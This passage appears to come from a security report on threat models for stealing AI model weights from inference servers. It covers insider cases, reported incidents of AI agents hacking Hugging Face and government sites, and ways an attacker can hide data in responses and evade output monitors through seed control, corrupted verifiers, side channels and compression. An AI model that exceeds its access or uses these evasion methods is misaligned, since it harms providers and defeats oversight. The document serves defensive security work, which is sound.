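For an inference server, an insider is a person with authorised access to the systems that hold or serve the weights, or an attacker who has taken over such access. This includes a technician at a cloud company who can open the server racks, but not a lawyer in the AI company's head office who has no access to those systems.

| Kind of insider | How they got access | Why they are hard to catch |
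| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious employee | The provider gave it to them for their job | Preparing a theft can look like ordinary work |
| Coerced or recruited employee | The provider gave it to them, and someone outside now pays or threatens them | They may have passed every background check before anyone approached them |
| Contractor or cloud operator | Another company employs them, and the provider trusts that company | The provider may not see their personnel files or all of their activity |
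| Outsider with stolen credentials | They took over an employee's account, key or session | The logs show a trusted colleague's name |

RAND's list of attack vectors includes bribery, extortion and "candidate placement", in which an attacker gets its own person hired. A placed candidate looks like any other employee. Screening before hiring has some chance of catching them, but it can't catch someone whom an attacker first threatens five years into the job.

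The number of insiders matters as much as their character. Suppose 200 people can read the fictional provider's weights, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning malicious or being recruited in a given year. If these chances are independent, there is an 18% chance that at least one of them will do so that year. With 20 people, it would be 2%. The 1 in 1,000 rate is invented, but giving fewer people access lowers the risk whatever the true rate is.

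#### An outsider in an engineer's session

After an engineer logs in, their computer keeps a token that proves who they are, so they don't have to enter a password for every command. An attacker who steals the token can act as the engineer until the session ends. This attacker counts as an insider because the server lets them do anything the engineer is allowed to do.

Unlike a malicious engineer, an intruder using an engineer's stolen credentials may not know where the provider keeps things and can't walk up to the machine. The real engineer might also notice something odd. The provider can remove the intruder by ending the session and resetting the credentials, but that wouldn't stop a malicious engineer from logging in again. Vetting staff does nothing against intruders. A rule that two engineers must approve any copy of the weights stops an employee who acts alone, but not an intruder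 who has stolen both engineers' sessions. A threat model should therefore state which sort of insider it means, and many need to include both.

#### A state-backed employee

RAND gives insiders as an example of OC3 and puts a government's most important operations in OC5, so an employee who works for a foreign government seems to belong in both. RAND says that its definitions, which are based on the resources behind an operation, take priority over its examples.

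An employee who copies files using only the access their job gives them is in OC3, even if the buyer is a government. If an intelligence agency directs the employee and supplies unpublished software flaws and a team of specialists to build tools for the target server, the operation is in OC4. It reaches OC5 only if the theft is one of a leading state's few highest-priority projects. OC4 is a sensible default for an employee whom a capable agency is actively directing.

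A team that puts every insider in OC3 will conclude that SL3 is enough for all of them. It would then lack countermeasures for the eight attack vectors that RAND considered feasible only for states, and an inside helper makes some of those easier to use.

### Insider cases at AI companies

The best-documented prosecution is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted him of seven counts each of economic espionage and trade secret theft for taking thousands of pages of confidential material. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), Ding joined Google in 2019 and began the thefts three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. Prosecutors said the material included chip blueprints and described the hardware and software that let Google's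 data centres train large AI models. The reported charges don't mention model weights.

In *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the US Justice Department said the thefts were for the benefit of the People's Republic of China. Part of its case was Ding's application to a talent programme, which it said promised that Ding's company's product would help China reach an international level of computing infrastructure. In August the judge left the theft counts in place but threw out all seven espionage counts, because the evidence didn't show that Ding intended or knew that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government. The judge called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the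 State Department has since sanctioned Ding's business network and that Ding is appealing.

On this evidence, Ding was at most an OC3 insider, and a disorganised one, yet he took thousands of pages from one of the world's largest technology companies. The case also shows that it is hard to establish that a state is behind an insider, even after an 11-day trial. A security team must choose its defences long before anyone could settle that question, so it should plan for the sponsors an insider could plausibly have.

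Another case is still at the charging stage. A grand jury indicted three Silicon Valley engineers for conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other technology companies, and prosecutors say confidential data went to Iran (U.S. Department of Justice, *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*).

The OpenAI recording case of October 2026 is more recent and less clear. On October 9 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI. Prosecutors say he hid a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room in late September. OpenAI's security staff found it two days later, and the FBI found a second, identical device in a bag at the office, according to Information Age's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office* (2026). OpenAI fired Alfozan. It said it had evidence of plans to place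 more devices around the building, but no indications that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, the Associated Press reported in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026).

Alfozan faces one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He pleaded not guilty in November, according to *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relayed a Wall Street Journal report. Prosecutors say the Saudi government originally paid for one-way tickets for his wife and son, and that a member of the Saudi military later rebooked them. His lawyer says this man is related to Alfozan's wife by marriage. Prosecutors also pointed to frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026).

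In a later motion, the defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working as an agent for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to presume their investigation was complete. On November 24, a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond (Bot Mutiny, *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*, 2026). Prosecutors asked another judge to reverse that decision, and a hearing was due on December 3 (KQED, *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*).

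Nobody has proved the allegations, and the public evidence doesn't establish that a state was involved. If they are true, the target was conversation, which makes the case more relevant to RAND's report on insights than to weight theft. Alfozan worked on the product team and reportedly had no clearance for the conference room, so his insider access to the building would not have extended to that room. We can't tell from his job whether he could reach an inference server. Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) want AI companies to control employees' access to sensitive information more tightly, which would help against the theft of both insights and weights.

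### Leaked weights, and what silence can show

By 2024, RAND had counted one irreversible leak of the weights of a model that was then among the best available, and possibly a second. In 2023 Meta shared its Llama model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. In early 2024 a Mistral model appeared online, and the company's chief executive said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked it. Both companies had already given copies to outsiders, so nobody had to break into an inference server or hide anything in its traffic.

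As of December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly reported a theft of weights from a running inference server. A case could have gone unnoticed in a court filing or a local news story, but a confirmed theft of a frontier model would be major news.

How reassuring that is depends on how likely a theft would be to become public. Let $p$ be the probability that a theft has happened, as estimated before considering the lack of reports, and let $d$ be the probability that the public would have heard about it by now. Then

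$$P(\text{theft} \mid \text{no reports}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose a team starts at $p$ = 20%. For a thief who wants to publish the weights, $d$ might be 90%, and the lack of reports lowers the estimate to about 2%. For an intelligence agency that runs the model privately, $d$ might be 10%, and the estimate falls only to about 18%.

These numbers are invented, but RAND's interviews support a low value of $d$ for states. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND adds that most advanced intruders stay in a system for years before being discovered, which is longer than many of today's models have existed. A victim might also discover a theft and not disclose it. The lack of publicly known thefts is therefore good evidence that nobody has stolen a frontier model and published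 it, but very weak evidence that no state has stolen one.

The distillation campaigns provide a little more evidence, since they suggest that the accused firms don't have the weights of the models they allegedly distil. A firm that had Claude's weights could generate as much training data as it liked on its own machines and wouldn't need thousands of fake accounts. An intelligence agency could still have the weights and not share them with the firms.

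### The AI system as an attacker

An AI system could also attack the servers that run it. *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that an OpenAI system hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026, and that researchers and policymakers worried about models breaking containment. In September OpenAI said that its advanced models may have targeted government websites. Nextgov/FCW, which published DiMolfetta and Croxton, reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an Education Department website. Neither incident is known to have involved stolen weights. A model that only answers questions has no permission to read the files that contain its weights, but a company that uses the same model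 as a coding agent on its internal systems may give it much the same access as an engineer. In its October statement on the recording case, OpenAI said its security programme covers threats from insiders, cybercriminals and nation states, and a model with an engineer's permissions is close to an insider. It has no obvious place on RAND's scale, which defines its classes by numbers of people, months and dollars, because a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once. A team could instead test which class of human operation the model can match, and repeat the test with every new model.

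## What the attacker controls and knows

If a bribed engineer, an intruder using that engineer's stolen session and an AI agent with the engineer's permissions can only change the text that leaves the inference server, a monitor that replays responses has the same chance of catching each of them. The chance changes if one of them can also edit the logs or read the seeds. The team designing the monitor therefore needs to know what the attacker controls and knows, and the attacker's identity matters mainly as a clue to that.

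A team can set an egress limit without knowing much about the attacker, because the limit works against any method of theft. A monitor's guarantee, however, always has conditions. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences for machine-learning models, treats the threat model as part of the defence, because nobody can test a security claim that doesn't state the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

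### An attacker in two places

Rinberg and colleagues divide the attacker into a sender on the inside and a receiver on the outside. The sender has full control of the inference server and can rewrite any response before it leaves. The receiver holds what looks like an ordinary account and chooses the prompts, the sampling settings and how often to send them. Before the theft begins, the two agree on a plan, which can include a secret key of any length.

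Neither the sender nor the receiver can do much alone. The sender has the weights, but data hidden in a response is useless until someone who knows how to read it collects it. Without the sender, the receiver gets only the output any customer would get. The receiver can also make the sender's job easier by choosing prompts that have many equally natural answers, such as a request for a poem rather than a request to multiply two numbers.

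Both parts of the attacker know the model, the sampling rule and how the monitor works. Few real attackers would know all this, but cryptographers overestimate the adversary on purpose, because a defence that holds against a well-informed attacker also holds against one who knows less. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also assume the attacker knows the detector. The attacker doesn't know which responses the verifier will check and, in some versions of the threat model, doesn't know the seed.

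### The theft as a game

Rinberg and colleagues define success precisely by modeling the theft as a game against a warden, which is any rule for deciding whether to flag a response.

1. The sender and receiver prepare. They don't yet know the data they will have to steal.
2. The game draws a challenge $X$, which is a string of $n$ random bits that stands for the weights, and a seed $\sigma$.
3. The sender sees both and writes a response $\hat{T}$ of at most $\ell$ tokens.
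4. The warden examines the response and the seed. If it flags the response, the attacker loses.
5. Otherwise the receiver reads the response and produces a guess $\hat{X}$. The attacker wins if $\hat{X} = X$.

In the standard game the receiver also gets the seed. In a restricted version it gets only the response.

Random bits are a convenient substitute for weights because nobody can compress them or guess one part from another. Real weights compress somewhat, so a team should set $n$ to the compressed size of the smallest copy worth stealing.

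A receiver that ignores the response and guesses will win with probability $2^{-n}$, so only success beyond that counts against the warden. Let $\mathcal{D}(\sigma)$ be the distribution of honest responses for a given seed. (It is a distribution because numerical noise can change the response even when the seed is fixed.) Let $W(\sigma, T) = 1$ mean that the warden flags response $T$. The warden is $(\alpha, \varepsilon)$-exfiltration secure if

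$$\Pr_{T \sim \mathcal{D}(\sigma)}[W(\sigma, T) = 1] \le \alpha \quad \text{for every seed } \sigma, \text{ and}$$

$$\Pr[\text{the attacker wins}] - 2^{-n} \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every attacker.}$$

$\alpha$ limits false alarms, and $\varepsilon$ limits the attacker's advantage over guessing. Either is easy to achieve without the other. A warden that flags everything has $\varepsilon = 0$ but also $\alpha = 1$, which would shut down the service. Flagging nothing avoids false alarms but doesn't stop any theft. A weaker form of the definition considers only attackers with realistic computing power.

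For example, a three-bit challenge has eight possible values, so a guess succeeds one time in eight. Suppose that for this prompt and seed the warden would accept any of four responses, because numerical noise could have produced each of them. Four responses can distinguish at most four challenges, so the attacker wins half the time, and $\varepsilon$ is 1/2 − 1/8 = 3/8. If the warden accepted only one response, the sender could convey nothing and the receiver would have to guess. How much the sender can convey depends on how many responses the warden would accept.

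The game is easier for the defender than real life in some respects. One flag ends the game, but at a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per response, the fictional provider would flag 50,000 honest responses a day if it checked them all, and it could easily overlook the attacker's response among them. If the verifier replays responses after delivery, the hidden data has already left by the time the verifier raises a flag. The one-flag rule fits a provider that holds each response until it passes, or one that reacts to flags firmly enough to stop the rest of the theft. The attacker also loses the game if a single bit is wrong, although a real thief would accept a copy of the weights with a few errors.

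### What the provider has to trust

The game also assumes that the system around it works properly. This mainly involves six assumptions, and a plausible insider could violate any of them.

In this threat model, data leaves only in the text of responses. This excludes the simplest theft, in which an engineer with valid credentials copies the weight files to outside storage. Rinberg and colleagues list that route separately and leave it to other defences. An insider like Linwei Ding, who took files from Google, would not need to send data out through responses.

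The same assumption rules out side channels, which carry information in something other than the text, such as the timing of packets. A network engineer or a cloud company's technician might be able to use one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) studies a harsher case, in which an outside inspector suspects the operator of the whole data centre. The operator could fake a hardware failure partway through a response of up to 8,000 tokens and convey about 13 bits by choosing where to stop, so a 256-bit key would take 20 faked failures. By the paper's estimate, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs has about 96 genuine failures a day, so 20 more might not stand out. A replay would show no errors, because every token that arrived is correct.

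Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway device that overwrites the unused parts of packet headers and sends packets in a fixed order on a fixed schedule. It would remove much of the timing channel, but nobody has built it yet, and it can't stop an operator who has another way to send data out, such as a hidden radio.

The guarantee holds only if the attacker doesn't control the verifier, since a corrupted verifier approves whatever the sender writes. An engineer who can install software on both the inference server and the verifier is the dangerous insider, because anyone who steals that engineer's session gets control of both. Rinberg and colleagues suggest having independent teams run several verifiers, or using a version of the code from before the break-in. The verifier doesn't have to be fast, so its code can be simple, which makes changes easier to review.

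The verifier also holds a copy of the weights, so it is a second target, but it needs to send out very little data. If the fictional provider checks 1% of its responses and the verifier may send out only one bit for each, pass or fail, that is 5 million bits, or 625 kilobytes, a day. Sending out a terabyte at that rate would take over 4,000 years.

The logs must be complete and accurate. An administrator of the gateway could omit a response, or record what the model would honestly have written while the receiver gets something else. In either case, the verifier would replay the records and find nothing wrong. The administrator could also change a record later. To detect such changes, the provider can combine the cryptographic hashes (short digital fingerprints) of all records into one value and store copies of it on several machines. If a record is altered, the value will no longer match.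 This check cannot detect a record that was false from the start, so the machine that writes the log must see the actual outgoing traffic and be outside the inference server's control.

The sender must not be able to predict or influence which responses the verifier checks. If 1% of responses carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If someone on the monitoring team tells the sender in advance which responses will be checked, the chance falls to zero for a sample of any size, because the sender can hide data only in the others.

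One remedy is to fix the records before drawing the sample. In *VeriLLM* (2025), a design for checking inference spread over many independent machines, each machine publishes a cryptographic commitment to its results, and a hash of all the commitments then determines which positions to check. However, the last machine to publish can work out the draw in advance, so it could try different versions of its results until it gets a favorable draw. Election auditors avoid this problem by fixing the list of ballots first and then using outside randomness, such as dice rolls. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) follows the same approach with a beacon, a public source that publishes fresh random numbers. A provider could commit to each hour's log and draw the sample from the next beacon value. The monitoring team then couldn't leak the list of sampled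 records in time for the sender to use it.

Every outgoing message must answer a logged request. Without this rule, the sender could transmit at any time, to any address, and the provider would have no prompt to replay. The person most likely to break the rule is an engineer who allows other traffic that seems harmless, such as crash reports or hardware diagnostics. The provider can't confirm a temperature reading, for example, by replaying a prompt. The rule doesn't limit how much data the sender can put in one response, so it works best alongside a cap on response length.

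The sixth assumption, that the attacker can't touch the randomness, needs more explanation because the published advice conflicts.

One capable attacker could break several assumptions at once, especially if the same administrator manages the gateway, the logs and the verifier. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that even leading developers have acknowledged they can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a state's intelligence service. A monitor built on these assumptions doesn't solve that problem, but it helps against an attacker who controls the inference server and not the systems around it.

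### Who chooses the seed

An engineer who maintains the sampling code could let the inference server choose its own seeds. The sender could then generate several honest responses to the same prompt and deliver whichever one conveyed the bits it wanted to send. Even a perfect replay with the recorded seed would not detect this, because every token would match. The method is slow because conveying 10 bits in a response takes around 1,000 attempts, and a strict, logged limit on retries would slow it further. It is safer for the gateway to set and record the seed before the inference server sees the request.

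Whether users should be allowed to set seeds is a harder question. Rinberg and colleagues make contradictory assumptions about this, but they advise providers against it in their recommended defences. Karvonen and colleagues, a group that includes several of the same people, ask providers to let users set a seed for each request.

The two groups suspect different parties. A customer who suspects the provider of secretly running a cheaper version of a model can check by replaying responses, which requires both the seed and the weights. This check therefore works only for models that anyone can download. In the weight-theft case, the provider suspects its own server, and the weights are secret. A provider of a closed model loses little outside scrutiny by refusing to let users set seeds, because its customers couldn't replay the responses anyway. A company that serves both open and closed models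 can have a different seed policy for each.

If a provider lets users set the seed, the receiver knows it, as in the standard game. A receiver with its own copy of the model could also search in advance for combinations of prompt and seed that leave the sender an unusual amount of choice. But user-set seeds don't let the sender pick among honest responses if the gateway records the seed first. They are less dangerous than seeds chosen by the server.

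Some customers want seeds only so that they can repeat a result. For them, the gateway could combine the user's seed with a secret key and pass on the hash,

$$\sigma' = H(K, \sigma).$$

The same request would still give nearly the same response, but the receiver couldn't compute $\sigma'$. The sender would know $\sigma'$, since the server needs it to choose tokens, and might try to smuggle it out. For this reason, Rinberg and colleagues require a seed longer than the response for their stricter guarantees.

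### Seed-blind and seed-aware attackers

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues distinguish two kinds of sender. A seed-aware sender can compute which token the verifier will expect at each position. It can limit its changes to positions where two candidates are almost tied, so that they look like benign mismatches. A seed-blind sender has the model's scores but not the seeded randomness, so it does not know which candidate the verifier expects. Some of its changes therefore fall where numerical noise would hardly ever cause a mismatch. Their monitor caught every simulated seed-blind attack but missed several seed-aware ones.

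Which of the two a team should assume depends on where the random draw takes place.

| Design | What the sender knows when it picks a token | Assume |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The inference server draws its own tokens from the seed | The expected token at every position | Seed-aware |
| A trusted machine releases the randomness one token at a time | The expected token at this position, but not at later ones | Seed-aware, with less ability to plan |
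| A separate machine receives the scores and draws the token | The scores only | Seed-blind |
| The server must commit to its choice before it learns the randomness | The scores only | Seed-blind |

For most providers, the seed-aware attacker is closer to the normal case than to a stress test, which is what Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues call it. Common serving software such as vLLM draws tokens on the machine that runs the model, so whoever controls that machine can read the seed. A team that assumes the attacker can't read the seed, without building one of the last two designs, is overestimating how well its monitor works.

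A separate sampler may add little delay. Cankaya and colleagues consider a similar exchange, in which the compute cluster sends about 50 candidate scores to a trusted device and gets back the chosen token. They estimate that it would add microseconds, or less than 0.02%, to a step that takes about 30 milliseconds, though the system doesn't exist yet. The provider would still have to replay responses, because a compromised server could send the sampler false scores.

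"Seed-blind" means that the sender doesn't know the seed. In the restricted game of Rinberg and colleagues, the sender knows the seed but the receiver doesn't, so results for one case don't carry over to the other. A threat model should state separately what the attacker's sender and receiver know about the seed.

### What the receiver needs

To read hidden data, the receiver has to know which other tokens the sender could have chosen at each point. In the tests by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, the API provided this by returning the probabilities of the leading candidates along with each token. They say the receiver needs only the tokens and these probabilities. But if the sender is seed-aware, the receiver presumably needs the seed too, because the seeded noise determines which candidate the verifier expects. A receiver who sets the seeds for their own requests already knows it.

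A provider can stop returning the probabilities, and the largest providers mostly have. When Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues checked in August 2026, Anthropic's message format had no field for them, OpenAI didn't list them among the features of GPT-5.6, and Google had marked its controls for them as deprecated for Gemini 3.x. The receiver they tested would fail on an API that doesn't return the probabilities.

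Rinberg and colleagues describe two ways a receiver could have its own source of probabilities. It might have stolen a small model earlier and now send prompts to that same model on the provider's API, while the sender hides a larger model's weights in the responses. Or it might have distilled a copy that is accurate for a narrow set of prompts and use only those prompts. A distillation campaign could therefore produce a decoder as well as a rival product. The first case is a good reason to keep a large model's weights off the machines that serve small ones. If the server runs a model that anyone can download and the thief wants users' conversations, hiding the probabilities does not help, because the receiver can compute them itself.

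A receiver with an imperfect copy will misread some of the sender's choices, so the sender has to add repetition, which slows the theft. The sender and receiver could also use a code that can be read from the text alone, without the probabilities. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues expect such a code to carry less data per token, so hiding the probabilities would slow the theft but not stop it.

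## How much data can leave, and how fast

Most defences for an inference server, such as hiding the token probabilities, only slow a theft down. Whether the delay is long enough depends on how quickly the thief could finish without it. A provider can estimate this from the size of its weights and the rate at which data leaves its servers, and it can lower that rate with an egress limit.

### Why a cap on traffic helps

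Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, gives the example of 2 TB of weights in a data centre that can send out only 1 GB a day. Copying the weights over the network would take 2,000 days, however the thief got in and however well they hid the data. The cap can't be lower than the traffic customers need, so the argument works only if that traffic is small compared with the weights. It also requires physical security good enough to stop a thief from carrying the weights out on a hard drive.

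In February 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggested in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* that a developer's best model might send out no more data over its lifetime than its weights take up. Greenblatt argued that if customers wanted vastly more text from a model than it had seen in training, the developer would usually do better to spend more on training a stronger one. Much of the text a model processes also consists of prompts, which don't have to leave the data centre.

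Compression would also help. The provider could put a weaker model, one it wouldn't mind losing, on both sides of the restricted link. When the weaker model correctly predicts the strong model's next word, almost no data has to cross the link.

Greenblatt applied this to a hypothetical GPT-6 with 100 TB of weights. If the model wrote a short book for every person on Earth, it would produce 8 × 10<sup>14</sup> tokens. Compressed to an optimistic 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights. But in an experiment for the post, Fabien Roger compressed small models' text to just under 1 bit per token, and 0.1 looked unlikely without further measures. At 1 bit per token, the books would take up as much space as the weights. Greenblatt gave the scheme about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break into the building, and about a 60% chance of at least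 being a useful line of defence.

In 2026 Rinberg, Carrell, Henniger and colleagues followed up the proposal with measurements in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* and an accompanying post, *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*. The post estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size, so a cap set at customer demand would delay a thief by only a day. The calculation wrongly puts a trillion tokens at 2 bytes each at 500 GB instead of 2 TB. It also assumes that half of all tokens are output, whereas a commenter on the post puts the share nearer 10%. Correcting both figures would leave the estimate roughly unchanged.

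The same commenter estimates 1 to 10 TB of output per data centre per day and 1 to 10 TB for a model's weights. By those estimates, models are much smaller than the 100 TB that Greenblatt imagined, while the volume of text has grown at least as fast. The fictional provider's yearly output is 365 times the size of its weights. For a provider like this, an egress limit can only delay theft.

### How much time it buys

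The post calculates how long a theft would take if the provider compressed its text and lowered the cap to match, and the thief took over the entire link.

| How the provider sends its text | Size relative to the original | Time to steal 1 TB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncompressed | 1 | 1 day |
| Compressed with a general language model | 0.18 | About 5 days |
| Compressed with a model adapted to the topic | 0.09 to 0.10 | About 10 days |
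| Rewritten briefly, then compressed | 0.03 to 0.04 | About 20 days |
| As ten yes-or-no answers to a smaller model | 0.0006 to 0.004 | 250 days, if it always worked |

The ten-day figure is the most useful because customers still get exactly the text the model wrote. But both sides of the link have to compute identical probabilities, and *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* warns that the numerical noise behind benign mismatches could make everything after the first disagreement unreadable. The 20-day figure comes from maths and coding problems, where a short answer is as good as a long one. That may not be true of other requests, such as stories.

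In the last row, a small model attempts the problem, asks the strong model ten yes-or-no questions and revises its answer. Only the ten answers cross the link. On the harder tests, this fixed 7% to 38% of the problems that the small model had got wrong and the strong model could solve. It fixed more on the easier tests, but the small model did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so most of the improvement there came from the extra thinking. According to the post, the method isn't ready for production.

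A real cap also needs some slack for busy periods. If the fictional provider allowed 1.5 TB a day, a thief could use the spare 0.5 TB each day and finish in two days without displacing any customer responses. Some rate limiters reduce this slack by allowing short bursts while enforcing a fixed daily total. As another commenter objected, though, the one-day estimate assumes that a thief takes over all of OpenAI's traffic for 24 hours and nobody notices. A thief who used a tenth of the traffic would need ten days.

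An egress limit does little to protect a private adapter, a file of perhaps 10 to 200 MB that adjusts a public model for one company's purposes. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates that a team of about 20 people generates 0.7 GB of outgoing traffic a day. At that rate, an attacker could copy out an adapter in about 20 minutes to 7 hours.

### Anthropic's egress controls

In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had put "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around the systems that hold its weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them as more experimental than its other security measures, most of which follow established practice. The company expected eventually to limit the rate of outbound data enough that stealing the weights before detection would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise seriously compromised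 its systems. Developing the controls had already helped it understand how data was leaving its internal systems. It also saw the controls as preparation for keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, if that ever became necessary.

Anthropic designed the protections as a whole to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, and put nation-state attackers and sophisticated insiders out of scope. A cap on outbound data limits all attackers equally while it is in force, but the out-of-scope attackers are the most likely to be able to disable or bypass it.

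The announcement gave no rate, so outsiders can't calculate how many days the controls would add to a theft. The 2026 post still lists the controls among Anthropic's defences. The extra days help only if someone is monitoring for theft, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own report, highlights a statement that offline monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all usage on sensitive clusters.

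### A formula for transfer time

Most thieves would want to stay hidden and so couldn't use the whole link. Brown and colleagues estimate how long such a theft would take, in days, and how likely it is to succeed:

$$T = \frac{M \times c}{E \times N \times s} \qquad\qquad P(\text{success}) = (1-p)^T$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for a text-only service | Where the value comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
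| $M$ | Size of the weights | 2.88 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits | 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each |
| $c$ | Size after compression, as a fraction of $M$ | 1 or 1/32 | No compression, or an extreme amount |
| $E$ | Data sent to each user per day | 240,000 bits | Ten pages of 500 words |
| $N$ | Accounts the thief uses each day | 200,000 | 0.2% of 100 million daily users |
| $s$ | Share of the output that can carry hidden data | 0.1 | Earlier research on hiding data in text |
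| $p$ | Chance of detection per day | 0.001 | An assumption |

With these values, the thief gets $E \times N \times s$ = 4.8 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits, or 600 MB, a day. Stealing the uncompressed weights takes 6,000 days, more than 16 years, and the chance of going undetected for that long is 0.999<sup>6000</sup>, or about 0.25%. Compressing the weights to 1/32 of their size cuts the time to 188 days and raises the chance of going undetected to about 83%.

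Other kinds of output increase $E$:

| What the average user receives each day | Uncompressed weights | Weights compressed to 1/32 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text only | 6,000 days, 0.25% success | 188 days, 83% success |
| Text and one image | 118 days, 89% | 3.7 days, 99.6% |
| Also 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days, 99.4% | 4.5 hours, over 99.9% |
| Also 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours, over 99.9% | 7 minutes, over 99.9% |

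The rows below the first apply when images, sound and video leave through the same servers that hold the language model's weights. A provider that generates these media on separate machines, connected to those servers by a low-bandwidth link, can keep its figures close to those in the text-only row.

The 6,000-day estimate differs from the one-day estimate for a full link almost entirely because it assumes the thief can use much less of the traffic. In the text-only case, 100 million users receive a total of 3 TB a day, so a thief with the whole link could take the 3.6 TB of weights in 1.2 days. The thief in the formula has 0.2% of the accounts and can use 10% of what they receive, which is one part in 5,000 of the traffic, so the theft takes 5,000 times as long.

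### How far weights compress

The evidence for compression to 1/32 is weaker than the table might suggest. Brown and colleagues compressed Qwen2-1.5B, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion parameters, restored it, and repaired the damage by briefly retraining it on about 0.01% as much text as the original training used. Companies that compress models to run them cheaply need the small version to work well, whereas a thief can repair the model after the theft. The researchers then tested the repaired model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, on which guessing scores about 25%.

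| Bits per parameter | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 (original) | None | 56.5 |
| 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 |
| 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 |
| 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 |

Brown and colleagues call the 1.15-bit result 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. It lowered the model's score by only 1.6 points. But the formula's 1/32 corresponds to 0.5 bits per parameter, which is slightly more compression than any result in the table. At 0.58 bits, the model lost 8.1 points, about a quarter of its margin over guessing, so a thief who used 32-fold compression to finish in 188 days would have a noticeably worse model than the one on the server. With 14-fold compression, the text-only theft takes about 430 days and succeeds 65% of the time.

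The method did worse on a larger model, Qwen2-7B, whose score fell from 70.5 to 48.5 at 1.5 bits per parameter. But the repair used only a twentieth of the text, so it's unclear whether larger models are harder to compress or just need more repair. At 3 bits, the method did no better than an existing one designed for running models efficiently.

The paper's figure of up to 100-fold compression "with minimal trade-offs" is based on weight error, the average difference between the original and restored weights. For Llama-3-70B, this error stayed very low at sizes down to 0.1 bits per parameter, a 160-fold reduction. But Brown and colleagues didn't run full capability tests on the restored model, and a low average error can hide damage to the weights that matter most. An earlier version, Brown and Mazeika's *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, claimed only up to 16-fold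 compression. A security team could reasonably plan for about 14-fold and treat 100-fold as a possibility that nobody has ruled out.

Even 14-fold compression would shorten other estimates of how long a theft takes. The fictional provider's 1 TB of weights would shrink to about 72 GB if each weight is 16 bits. A thief using the full capacity of the uncapped link could take that in under two hours. Rinberg and colleagues' monitor lets through up to 5 GB of hidden data a day, so 72 GB could leave in about two weeks instead of the 200 days needed for 1 TB.

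### Weak points in the formula

The least realistic assumption is that the daily chance of detection stays at 0.1% whatever the thief does. If that were true, a thief should always copy data out as fast as possible, because the risk of being caught would depend only on how long the theft took. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they don't account for how the thief's behavior affects the chance of detection.

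Suppose instead that the chance of detection is proportional to the amount stolen each day, $r$, so that $p = kr$ for some constant $k$. The theft takes $Mc/r$ days, and

$$P(\text{success}) = (1 - kr)^{Mc/r} \approx e^{-kMc}$$

as long as the daily chance is small. The rate $r$ has dropped out, so going faster or slower makes no difference, and only the total amount matters. If $k$ is set to match the text-only case, the uncompressed theft with images still takes 118 days, but its chance of success falls from 89% to about 0.2%. The compressed text-only theft stays at 83%. The danger from compression thus survives the change of assumption, while the danger from images might not. The truth could lie in between, because a stolen megabyte inside an image may look less suspicious than a megabyte spread over thousands of pages of text.

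The value of $p$ also matters a great deal. With a 0.1% daily chance of detection, an intruder goes unnoticed for nearly three years on average. If the provider could raise that chance to 1%, the 188-day theft's chance of success would fall from 83% to about 15%.

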